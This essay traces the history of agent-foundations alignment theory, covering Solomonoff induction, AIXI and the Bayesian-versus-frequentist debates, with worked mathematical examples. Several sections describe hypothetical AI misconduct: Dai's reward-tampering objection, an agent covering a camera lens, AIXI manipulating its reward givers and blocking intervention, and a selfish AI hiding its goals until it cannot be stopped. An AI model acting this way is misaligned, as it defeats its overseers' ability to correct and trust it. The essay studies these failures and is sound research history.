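# How early online debates about induction shaped the theory of AI alignment

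## Bayesian updating, the universal prior and AIXI

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. One branch, agent foundations, studies idealized agents through theorems and definitions instead of experimenting on existing systems. Between about 2002 and 2016, several of its central problems began as arguments on mailing lists and blogs about how a perfect reasoner would learn from evidence and act on what it learned. Most participants took the same mathematics for granted: Bayes' rule, a starting distribution over computer programs that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's work.

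### Hume's problem and Bayes' rule

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Sun has risen every morning on record, so people expect it to rise tomorrow. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies that step. Logic doesn't, because there is no contradiction in a world where the Sun rises a trillion times and then stops. Adding the premise that the future will resemble the past doesn't help, because the only evidence for it is that it has held so far, and relying on that evidence is also induction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces a line of work from Hume's question through Bayes and Laplace to Solomonoff, and argues that Solomonoff's theory is its endpoint.

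Bayes' rule takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject a friend published in 1763, two years after Bayes's death. A reasoner who follows the rule starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a probability before seeing any evidence. These starting probabilities are the prior. Each hypothesis in turn assigns a probability to every possible observation. When evidence E arrives, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

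P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of H, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if H is true. P(E) is the average of P(E | H) over all the hypotheses on the list, weighted by their priors. Changing probabilities this way is called conditioning.

Suppose an urn holds either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white balls, and someone draws balls one at a time, replacing each before the next draw. With a prior of 1/2 on each hypothesis, a first black ball raises the probability of "all black" to 2/3, a second to 4/5, and a third to 8/9. Someone who starts with a prior of 1/100 on "all black" reaches only about 2/100 after the first black ball, and needs seven in a row before "all black" becomes the likelier hypothesis. With enough evidence, the two people's probabilities will converge, unless one of them started at zero, because no amount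 of evidence can raise a prior of zero.

An old proposal for choosing a prior is to treat all possibilities alike, but there is more than one way to do so. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of 1,000 draws from an urn whose mixture is unknown. One reasoner might give equal probability to every possible number of black balls, from 0 to 1,000. After drawing ten black balls in a row, this reasoner expects an eleventh with probability 11/12. Another might give equal probability to each of the 2^1000 possible sequences of colours. That seems just as fair, but it gives the eleventh ball a probability of 1/2 of being black, and would give the thousandth the same probability even after 999 black ones. This second reasoner obeys Bayes' rule but learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones, so Hume's problem remains as the problem of choosing a prior. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal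 probabilities are impossible, because any positive probability added to itself enough times exceeds one.

Conditioning also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses under consideration. This assumption is called realizability, and its failure is called misspecification. Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever heads lead by a few tosses, the reasoner becomes nearly certain of 70%, and whenever tails lead by a few, nearly certain of 30%. The reasoner keeps switching between the two forever, and nothing in the calculation indicates that both are false.

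### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff addressed both difficulties by putting every computer program on the list and giving short programs more weight than long ones. To make this exact, he needed a definition of "program" that did not depend on any particular computer, and Alan Turing had supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means that when given a coded description of any other Turing machine, they produce the same output as that machine. A laptop running software does the same thing, except that its memory is limited.

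Fix one universal machine, U, and every string of symbols gets a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov introduced in the 1960s, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. One thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A thousand digits taken from a random source almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves, so the shortest program has to contain them all. Most long strings are like this, for the plain reason that there are far too few short programs to go round. A different choice of U would change these lengths, though by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

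No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. A search for ever shorter programs that print x approaches K(x) from above, but a shorter candidate may still be running, and it might eventually print x or run forever. Turing proved that no general method can determine which.

The universal prior gives each program p the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so that every extra bit of length halves the weight. There is a physical picture behind the formula. Feed U with coin flips, one bit per flip. The chance that the flips spell out a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, and for a 5-bit program it is 1/32. The probability that a sequence begins with the string x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes it as

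ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p for which U(p) begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that are just a shorter program with useless bits on the end, so the weights add up to at most one, as probabilities should. They may add up to less because some programs stop producing output, in which case the weights are usually rescaled to add up to one.

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning this prior on the data seen so far. For example, if the only programs are a 3-bit one that prints 0000… and a 5-bit one that prints 0101…, their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, gives prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

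| Data so far | Weight of 0000… | Weight of 0101… | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both programs print 0 first, so a first 0 leaves the weights unchanged. If the next digit is 1, it rules out the shorter program, and the longer one gets all the weight. The procedure is the same with all the programs on the list instead of two. Rathmanner and Hutter see the procedure as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Occam's preference for the simplest one.

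The universal prior also covers random sources. A weighted mixture of programs that each print a fixed sequence can behave like a loaded die, even though no single one of them describes the die correctly. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the mixture over all deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture over all probability distributions that a computer can calculate. The complexity of a random source μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. For a fair coin that program is very short, even though the sequences the coin produces are as complex as sequences can be.

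### What Solomonoff proved

The case for the universal prior rests on a theorem as much as on the appeal of simplicity, and the two-program example contains the idea of the proof. If the true sequence is 0101…, the predictor gives probability 1 to the first symbol, 0.2 to the second and 1 to every symbol after that. The product of these probabilities is 0.2, which is the prior weight of the true program. In the full theory, other programs may print the same sequence, so the product can be larger than that weight, but it can never be smaller. A predictor that initially assigns the true program a weight w can therefore be badly surprised only a limited number of times, because each such surprise multiplies the product by a number well below one.

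One inequality turns this into a bound on errors. If the predictor gives probability a to the symbol that actually comes, its squared error is (1 − a)², which is at most −½ ln a. Summed over all symbols, the squared error is therefore at most ½ ln(1/w). In the example, this bound is 0.80 and the actual total is 0.64, all of it from the second symbol. Under the universal prior, w is at least 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the sequence, so the bound becomes (ln 2 / 2) × K.

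In 1978 Solomonoff proved the version that covers random sources. Take any source μ of zeros and ones whose probabilities a computer can calculate. At each step, compare the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next symbol's being 0 with the true probability, and square the difference. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

up to an additive constant that does not depend on μ. (Rathmanner and Hutter print the bound without the ½, because they add up the errors on both symbols.) For a source of 1,000 bits, this comes to about 347. Such a budget would cover roughly 34,700 predictions that are each off by 0.1, or about 1,390 that are each off by one half. An infinite sequence with a finite total of errors has to have errors that shrink towards zero, so in the long run the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

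Hutter extended the result from probabilities to the mistakes that come from acting on them. Compare two forecasters who must guess each symbol outright, one using the universal prior and one who knows μ. If the informed forecaster expects to make L mistakes over some period, the other expects at most

2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2 √(L × ln 2 × K(μ))

more. When the source is deterministic, L is zero, and a 1,000-bit source can cause no more than about 1,386 mistakes in all of time. When the source is noisy the excess can keep growing, but only with the square root of L, so the average cost per guess goes to zero. On the strength of such bounds Hutter considers it fair to say that, computation aside, the problem of sequence prediction has a universal solution.

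The bound is strong, but three features limit its practical value. First, it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source that prints a million zeros and then something intricate is computable, and the bound permits a burst of mistakes at the change. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that in general there is no way of knowing how far the future will resemble the past. Second, the bound assumes realizability, which here means that some computer program describes the true source. They consider this a very weak assumption because, they argue, every physical theory in use has precise rules from which a computer could calculate the probabilities. Third, Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computation. The sum defining ξ runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, so ξ can be approximated from below but not calculated exactly. A practical approximation may not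 keep the guarantee, because realizability fails if the approximation leaves out the program that describes the true source.

### From prediction to action: AIXI

In the years around 2000, Hutter developed AIXI to extend Solomonoff's theory from predictors, which only observe a sequence, to agents, whose actions affect what they observe next. He described it at length in a technical report dated January 2003, and the same text appeared in 2007 as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The agent's lifetime is m cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a number rₖ, the reward. In chess, an action would be a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

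AIXI is the agent that chooses actions by the following rule, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives in a single line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a possible environment, a program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights, under the universal prior, of all the environments that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The result is the weight of one complete possible history. The square bracket holds the total reward in that history from the present cycle to the end. The alternating Σ and max signs work backwards from the last cycle to the present one. Each Σ averages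 over what the environment might return, since the agent does not control it, and each max takes the agent's best action. The "arg max" at the front returns the action that begins the best plan. Past cycles enter the formula as they actually happened, which eliminates any program that contradicts them, and AIXI learns only through this elimination.

A choice between two levers shows how the parts interact. Suppose only two environments remain, again with lengths of 3 and 5 bits and so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in both. The right lever gives nothing in the 3-bit environment and 3 in the 5-bit one. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for the left lever and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten cycles left, pulling left every time yields 10, but pulling right once reveals which environment is real. If it is the 5-bit one,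 which has probability 0.2, AIXI keeps pulling right and collects 30. If it is the 3-bit one, which has probability 0.8, AIXI switches to the left lever and collects 9. The average is 13.2, so AIXI tries the right lever first. It therefore explores when enough cycles are left, even though its formula has no term for curiosity.

The guarantees for AIXI are weaker than those for prediction. Hutter points out that no agent can satisfy a bound like the one on the forecaster's extra mistakes. A forecaster sees the next symbol even after a wrong guess, but an agent's first mistake may permanently rule out better outcomes, whatever it learns later. Hutter does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also expects AIXI to be universally optimal, in the sense that no other program could learn significantly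 faster, but he presents this as a claim to support with arguments, and the theorem does not establish it.

The model also separates the agent from the world. They exchange symbols, but each has working memory that the other cannot access, so AIXI has no representation of itself as part of the world.

AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as the universal prior it uses. Adding up the weights of all the environments that fit the history requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the right output, including those that have not yet produced any. Hutter shows that a computer could produce a series of provisional actions that eventually settles on the one AIXI would take. But nobody could tell when the series had settled, and it converges extremely slowly.

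### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, caps computing time per cycle at t and program length at l bits. Hutter works out but rejects the obvious approach of applying both caps to the environments and leaving the planning unchanged. In chess, the resulting agent would be guaranteed to outplay any player that searches all the moves by brute force in time t, but such players are very poor.

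AIXItl instead searches through whole agents. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. A program that overestimated its reward could be chosen over a better one, so AIXItl admits only programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate. Before its first action, it generates every string of a fixed length, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the corresponding programs, except those longer than l. If a program doesn't answer within t steps, its estimate counts as zero for that cycle.

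Each cycle takes time of order t × 2^l, because there are about 2^l programs of length up to l and each may run for t steps. The search for proofs is separate and happens only once, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. The computation is infeasible even for tiny programs. If l is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, there could be around 10^30 candidates to run in every cycle.

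Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the limits t and l. He compares agents by the reward they estimate for themselves, and includes only those with a short enough proof that they do not overestimate it. This excludes programs that perform well but whose estimates cannot be verified in a proof of the permitted length. Programs that perform well but underestimate their reward are ranked too low. So the theorem does not establish that AIXItl would outperform the best program of its size in actual reward.

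Hutter acknowledged in 2012 that AIXItl was still computationally intractable. By then he and his colleagues had an approximation that could run, which replaced the sum over programs with a method from data compression and the exhaustive planning with random sampling. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The people who argued about AIXI online, though, were interested in the exact definition, because it completely specified a very intelligent agent in one line, and anyone who knew the mathematics could ask what such an agent would do.

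### Where the arguments took place

The discussions moved between a handful of venues over two decades.

| Began | Venue | Founder and subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | everything-list | Wei Dai; the idea that all possible universes exist |
| 2000 | SL4 | Eliezer Yudkowsky; transhumanism and superintelligent AI |
| early 2000s | AGI list | the design of general-purpose AI |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Robin Hanson, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer; human rationality |
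| 2009 | LessWrong | Yudkowsky; reasoning, decision-making and AI |
| 2018 | AI Alignment Forum | the LessWrong team; technical alignment research |

Most of these dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, which dates the first message on SL4 to 6 February 2000. But according to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, Yudkowsky created the list "around 2001".

Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, took part in almost all of these debates. The universal prior was one of his main interests from the start. *ANNOUNCE* (Dai, 1998), the message that invited people to join everything-list, listed among its topics what prior a person should hold about which universe they are in. A year later Dai recommended Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity to everyone on the list. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows him starting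 threads on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and writing on LessWrong from 2009 onwards, often on the same questions.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved from SL4 to Overcoming Bias and then to LessWrong. According to LessWrong's history, he tried to teach Bayes' theorem to people on SL4, failed, and largely withdrew from the list to work on AI safety directly. By that account, he returned to teaching because the research was going more slowly than he wanted. LessWrong started with his essays from Overcoming Bias, and some of its users came from SL4. Hanson, an economist, kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog after LessWrong split off. Early contributors to Overcoming Bias also included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Carl Shulman, who later worked on AI risk. Paul Christiano, whose work on alignment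 became widely influential, was a notable writer on LessWrong.

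## Mailing-list arguments about AIXI, 2002–2003

AIXI drew two objections on mailing lists. In April 2002, Dai argued on everything-list that an agent built to maximize reward would learn to cheat whatever calculated the reward. In early 2003, Yudkowsky told the AGI list that AIXItl could not cope with an opponent identical to itself. He argued with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, among others.

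### Dai's objection to the reward signal

The 2002 exchange grew out of a thread about decision theory, the study of how to choose well. In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked who else was interested in how the theory applies if all possible universes exist. He recommended a paper by the economist Barton Lipman on agents who don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. A week later, Hutter joined the thread and invited the list to discuss AIXI, which he introduced as a decision-maker that is optimal in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

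Dai answered the next day, in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002). He wrote that an intelligent being presumably wants things other than a large number, but the agent in Hutter's model only maximizes the sum of its rewards. Its real goals must be in the part of the environment that calculates those rewards, and this evaluator must judge how well the agent's decisions serve them. If the evaluator is less intelligent than the agent, the agent can exploit its weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything, and Dai gave drug abusers as an example. Assuming a clever enough evaluator doesn't help, because someone still has to explain how to build it.

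Suppose an agent is meant to clean a building, and a camera gives it a reward for every hour in which no dirt is visible. The agent can earn the reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the lens. AIXI maximizes only reward, so it has no reason to prefer cleaning. This is consistent with everything Hutter proved, since an agent that covers the lens is maximizing its reward. An agent that is better at maximizing reward is also better at finding ways to get it without cleaning.

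Dai's condition that the evaluator match the agent's intelligence is too strong for some tasks. A pocket calculator can check the factors of a large number, even if finding them took great ingenuity. But the evaluator is a physical object, and an agent that cannot make wrong factors multiply to the right number may still be able to tamper with the calculator.

Dai wanted to move the evaluation into the agent. This would first require a formal way to state objectives about the internal state of the environment, as well as about the information the agent receives from it. Otherwise, he argued, the theory could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. It would then require an algorithm that could pursue any such objectives and was provably close to optimal. Dai expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the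 internal states of arbitrary programs. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and two of them can produce identical outputs while working differently inside. A designer who wants clean floors would therefore need a rule for finding the floor in every program.

Dai later recalled that Hutter did not respond to the email, but Hutter discussed the problem in his 2005 book. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, just as most people avoid hard drugs, because the hack was unlikely to improve its long-term survival.

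That reply works only if tampering puts later rewards at risk. Suppose AIXI has 100 cycles left and honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, for a total of 60. Tampering takes 10 cycles, which earn nothing, and then yields 1 per cycle, for a total of 90. Honest work is better only if someone is likely to intervene before tampering has earned more than honest work would. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the intervention, so its concern for survival could make it more dangerous. A LessWrong commenter later made the same point, that AIXI would be inclined to take control of its rewards and prevent anyone from interfering.

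### Yudkowsky's challenge to AIXItl

The argument on the AGI list was partly about whether AI safety needed a theory at all. Goertzel thought researchers would learn how to give an AI good values mainly by experimenting with real systems, and he was unsure whether a systematic theory was necessary or even possible. Yudkowsky replied that without a theory, nobody could tell whether they needed one. He described a programmer who builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation serves its interests. The AI cooperates as long as it depends on the programmer, so the method appears to work. Once the AI is far more intelligent than the programmer, cooperation no longer serves its interests, and it has a reason to hide this until nobody can stop it.

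Yudkowsky valued AIXI as a test of people's intuitions about such failures because its definition is complete, so nobody can defend it, as they could an unfinished design, by saying that the final version will have a feature that solves the problem. He asked Goertzel to imagine applying his plan for teaching morality to AIXI. If the plan would wipe out humanity and Goertzel failed to notice, Yudkowsky asked, would he admit that he wasn't ready to build a superhuman AI? Goertzel answered that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI and that his team understood Novamente far more deeply. He also objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. Yudkowsky agreed and said that his conclusion rested on unpublished theory, which left Goertzel unable to check it.

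He made a separate claim that had nothing to do with morality and that others could check. He said there was a fair, physically realizable challenge, scored only by reward, that AIXItl could not solve but that a person whose thinking fits within the same limits of time t and length l could solve by rational reasoning.

Legg guessed that the challenge involved Gödel's theorem. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that people can see that such statements are true, and that human minds therefore cannot be computer programs. Legg imagined giving AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some like Gödel's, and rewarding it for each one it correctly judged true or false. He thought this sounded too much like Penrose and suspected that Yudkowsky had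 something else in mind.

Yudkowsky confirmed that he did, and argued that AIXItl would do well on Legg's test. Gödel's theorem shows that if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true but unprovable, and the system itself can prove that conditional. A person who calls the statement true is also assuming that the axioms are consistent, which people believe because nobody has found a contradiction so far. This is induction, which AIXItl can also do. After losing reward for a wrong answer, it would adopt a more complex rule. In the limit, it would learn the examiner's own rule if that rule fitted within t and l, and otherwise would do at least as well as a comparable person.

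Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to far outperform people at this. After a run of successes, a person might answer "true" out of habit, even to a sentence such as "this person will never call this sentence true", and so make the sentence false.

### Playing against a copy

The weakness Yudkowsky had in mind shows up in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Typical rewards for one player are as follows.

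| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so most game theorists consider it the rational choice. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the opponent is an exact copy of the player, with the same information, the two will make the same choice. They will then get either 3 each or 1 each, so cooperating looks better. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

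Dai pointed out on the AGI list that game theorists did not generally accept superrationality. Yudkowsky replied that Dai's own definition of expected utility led to it. Dai had weighted each possible state of the multiverse by its probability of being the actual one if the agent chose a given action. If an agent playing against its own copy cooperates, the copy has cooperated too, so only states in which both cooperate get any weight.

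Yudkowsky called his principle the Golden Law. In *Re: Status of Superrationality* (Yudkowsky, 2003), a message to another mailing list that May, he explained it as the observation that sufficiently similar decision processes give correlated outputs, wherever they run. An agent should therefore choose as if it controlled the output of the shared process, not just its own body. He was answering Finney, who had defended the game theorists' position that an irrational action can sometimes lead to a greater payoff. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he disagreed with them about what rationality is. His claim that a person would pass the test therefore depends on the person, since two copies of a conventional game theorist would both defect and get 1 each.

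A more basic difficulty is that AIXItl cannot simulate itself. The programs it considers may run for at most t steps per cycle, but AIXItl needs about t × 2^l. If t is 1,000 and l is 20, AIXItl takes about a billion steps. The unlimited AIXI has the same problem, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. So neither agent can consider the hypothesis that its opponent is running the same calculation.

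Two copies of AIXI need not defect against each other, because an agent can predict its copy without simulating it. AIXI receives each observation after it acts, so a very short program can describe an opponent whose move always matches AIXI's own. Suppose AIXI considers only that program, with a weight of 0.2, and one in which the opponent always defects, with a weight of 0.8. Defecting earns 1 under either program, while cooperating earns 3 if the opponent matches AIXI's move and 0 if it always defects.

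AIXI therefore defects with one round left, but with ten left it cooperates to find out which program is right. Its copy makes the same calculation and also cooperates. This rules out the program that always defects, and both keep cooperating to the end.

AIXI can learn that its opponent's moves match its own, even though it cannot represent the reason. Whether it would learn this with the full list of programs depends on their weights. Some programs describe opponents that punish any attempt at cooperation, and if these have enough weight, AIXI may never try to cooperate. AIXItl faces a further obstacle because it follows a program's advice only if a proof shows that the program never overestimates its reward. In a single game, a person who learns that the opponent is a copy can reason from that fact alone, whereas AIXI would need earlier experience that made a matching move likely.

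Hutter's theorem still holds even if AIXItl fails the challenge, because the theorem compares agents in the same environment, and in this game the opponent changes with the player. The person plays against a copy of the person, and AIXItl plays against another AIXItl. If AIXItl played against the person's cooperative copy instead, it could defect and earn 5. The challenge is fair in the sense that every player faces a copy of itself, and this kind of fairness matters for software because software is easy to copy. Yudkowsky had therefore found a realistic situation that Hutter's guarantee doesn't cover, though he had not shown that AIXItl would lose every version of the game.

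The record of others' responses is patchy. Yudkowsky quoted Goertzel as writing "I don't see this, nor do I believe it" about the claim that people could solve problems that AIXI could not, but the quotation includes no reasons. Legg's guess about Gödel was not a response to the copy argument, so it doesn't show what he thought of that argument.

Hutter kept a selection of posts from the list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, but its passages are unsigned and undated and don't include the copy argument. His page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) dates the AGI-list discussion only to 2002 and 2003. Most of the selection is about how much computation the approach needs. One writer, almost certainly Goertzel, considered the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically" because AIXItl has to try so many programs.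 Another estimated that the exponential computation might be small enough in practice for human-level AI on silicon. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Hutter's definition of AIXItl, in which every extra bit of program length doubles the computation.

### Links to later research

Dai's email is the earliest known statement of the reward objection to AIXI in these circles, and researchers reached similar conclusions about a decade later. According to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, a LessWrong article, Daniel Dewey showed in 2011 that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify whatever produces their rewards. In 2012, according to the same article, Bill Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid this if it has some foreknowledge of its environment and a utility function defined over its own model of the world. Hibbard's result is close to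 what Dai had asked for, but the similarity doesn't show that either researcher had read the email.

Dai seems to have partly forgotten the argument. In a LessWrong discussion around 2011, he asked whether Yudkowsky had ever published a planned critique of AIXI, then found after some searching that he had made a version of the argument himself. The argument continues most clearly in Dai's own work. His essay *Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes agents like AIXI, whose utility depends on what they perceive, from agents whose utility depends on the state of the world.

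There is better evidence that the copy argument led to later work. In his message of May 2003, Yudkowsky called for a "timeless formulation of decision theory". His later paper *Timeless Decision Theory* represents the decision-maker as a computational process and recommends cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, for much the same reason as the Golden Law. He also co-wrote *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), on programs that can cooperate after reading each other's code.

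AIXI's inability to represent itself came up again on LessWrong as the anvil problem, the worry that an agent with no concept of its own body might destroy that body. Hutter later returned to self-prediction as a co-author of *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), which defines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. The paper's stated motivation is the success of game-playing systems that combine planning with learning, such as AlphaZero, rather than the earlier debates about AIXI.

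## Bayes as the standard of good reasoning, and the statisticians' objections

The mailing-list arguments about AIXI mostly did not question its assumption that an ideal reasoner starts with a prior and conditions it on evidence. Yudkowsky defended that assumption in essays written between 2005 and 2008. He relied heavily on the American physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* treats probability as an extension of logic. Statisticians had argued about the same assumption for decades, and some of its critics use Bayesian methods every day.

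### Probability as a law

Yudkowsky (2005), in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, compares probability to a lump of clay. A forecaster has a fixed amount to spread over the possible outcomes, so putting more on one leaves less for the others. Suppose an experiment yields a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory assigns 90% probability to 51, while a vague theory spreads 90% evenly over the fifties, giving each number 9%. A result of 51 fits both theories but shifts the odds by ten to one towards the precise one. If three runs instead give 52, 51 and 58, the odds shift by about 800 to 1 towards the vague theory, because the precise theory assigned only about 0.1% to each number other than 51. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper had long advised scientists to prefer theories that make risky predictions, and on this account the advice follows from the arithmetic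 of conditioning.

The essay also discusses how to score forecasters. A good rule should reward people for stating the probabilities they actually believe, and it should give the same total whether two results count as one prediction or as two. Someone who gives 60% to the first result and then 25% to the second has given 15% to the pair. So the score for 0.15 must equal the sum of the scores for 0.6 and 0.25, which leads to a logarithmic score. Penalizing the squared error also rewards honesty, but it doesn't meet the second requirement.

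*Beautiful Probability* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a larger claim, that most statisticians think of their methods as tools but probability theory is a law, like the second law of thermodynamics. No engine running between two given temperatures can be more efficient than Carnot's ideal engine, and this limit applies to cars even though nobody can put a Carnot engine in one. Similarly, the exact Bayesian answer is often impractical to compute, but a practical method works to the extent that it approximates that answer. For example, fitting a line by least squares gives the same result as a Bayesian calculation that assumes normally distributed errors and a uniform prior over the line's parameters. A common refinement, which penalizes large coefficients, corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

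*My Bayesian Enlightenment* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a smaller example of a hidden assumption. A mathematician with two children remarks that at least one of them is a boy. The probability that both are boys depends on how she chose her remark. If a parent of a boy and a girl would always mention the boy, the probability is 1/3, because ruling out two girls leaves three equally likely cases. If that parent would mention the boy only half the time, it is 1/2. Someone told Yudkowsky that orthodox statistics gives 1/3 because nobody can know how likely she was to make either remark. He replied that 1/3 also assumes a probability, since it requires that a parent of a boy and a girl mention the boy with probability 1.

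In the same essay, Yudkowsky says he had seen people, himself included, propose ways to make AI safe because they seemed like good ideas. Jaynes offered a stricter standard, which was to derive the only correct method and show where the alternatives lead to contradictions. He wrote that he threw out his earlier theories and began trying to extend probability and decision theory to minds that can reason about and change themselves. Much of agent foundations research has the same aim.

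### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

Probability is a law in this sense only if every other way of handling uncertainty is inconsistent. Yudkowsky relied on two main arguments for this claim.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. One argument for Bayesian reasoning is that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability would accept such a set. The argument treats a degree of belief as a price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who believes a statement to degree q should be willing to take either side of a bet that costs q dollars and pays one dollar if the statement is true. Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on rain for 60 cents and a ticket on no rain for 50 cents. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so she loses 10 cents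 whatever the weather. If her probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect the dollar. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to one dollar. Similar bets can be made against someone who breaks the other rules of probability, and bets placed before and after evidence arrives extend the argument to conditioning.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, was unimpressed by the Dutch book argument. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014) imagines a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars when a colleague insists on checking that no subset of its trades could lose money. The trader doesn't think the check is worth the time, and Steinhardt would likewise rather match reality than be consistent. Someone in a desert who every morning assigns a probability of 0.99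 to rain and 0.01 to no rain is safe from this kind of Dutch book, despite being badly wrong about the weather. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wasn't proposing that anyone add a consistency checker to their tools. He argued that if a set of rules produces Dutch books even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge, some of its answers must be wrong, so it can't be the right ideal. The two positions are compatible, because the argument rules out inconsistent ideals but doesn't show that a consistent reasoner will be accurate.

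The other argument doesn't mention money. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox assumed that a degree of belief is a real number and that two rules hold. The belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A. The belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given A. Call the function that combines these two beliefs F. There are two ways to build up a belief in "A and B and C", depending on which pair comes first, and both must give the same result:

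F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Cox proved that any sufficiently smooth F with this property becomes multiplication when degrees of belief are put on a suitable scale. If the rule for "not A" meets a similar condition, degrees of belief can be converted into probabilities, much as odds can.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, found that the reasoning about "A and B and C" establishes the equation only for values of x, y and z that the reasoner's beliefs take. If there are finitely many possible situations, there are finitely many such values, and the reasoning does not constrain F between them. In *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern constructed a finite case that has a smooth F and obeys both of Cox's rules, but no change of scale turns its beliefs into probabilities.

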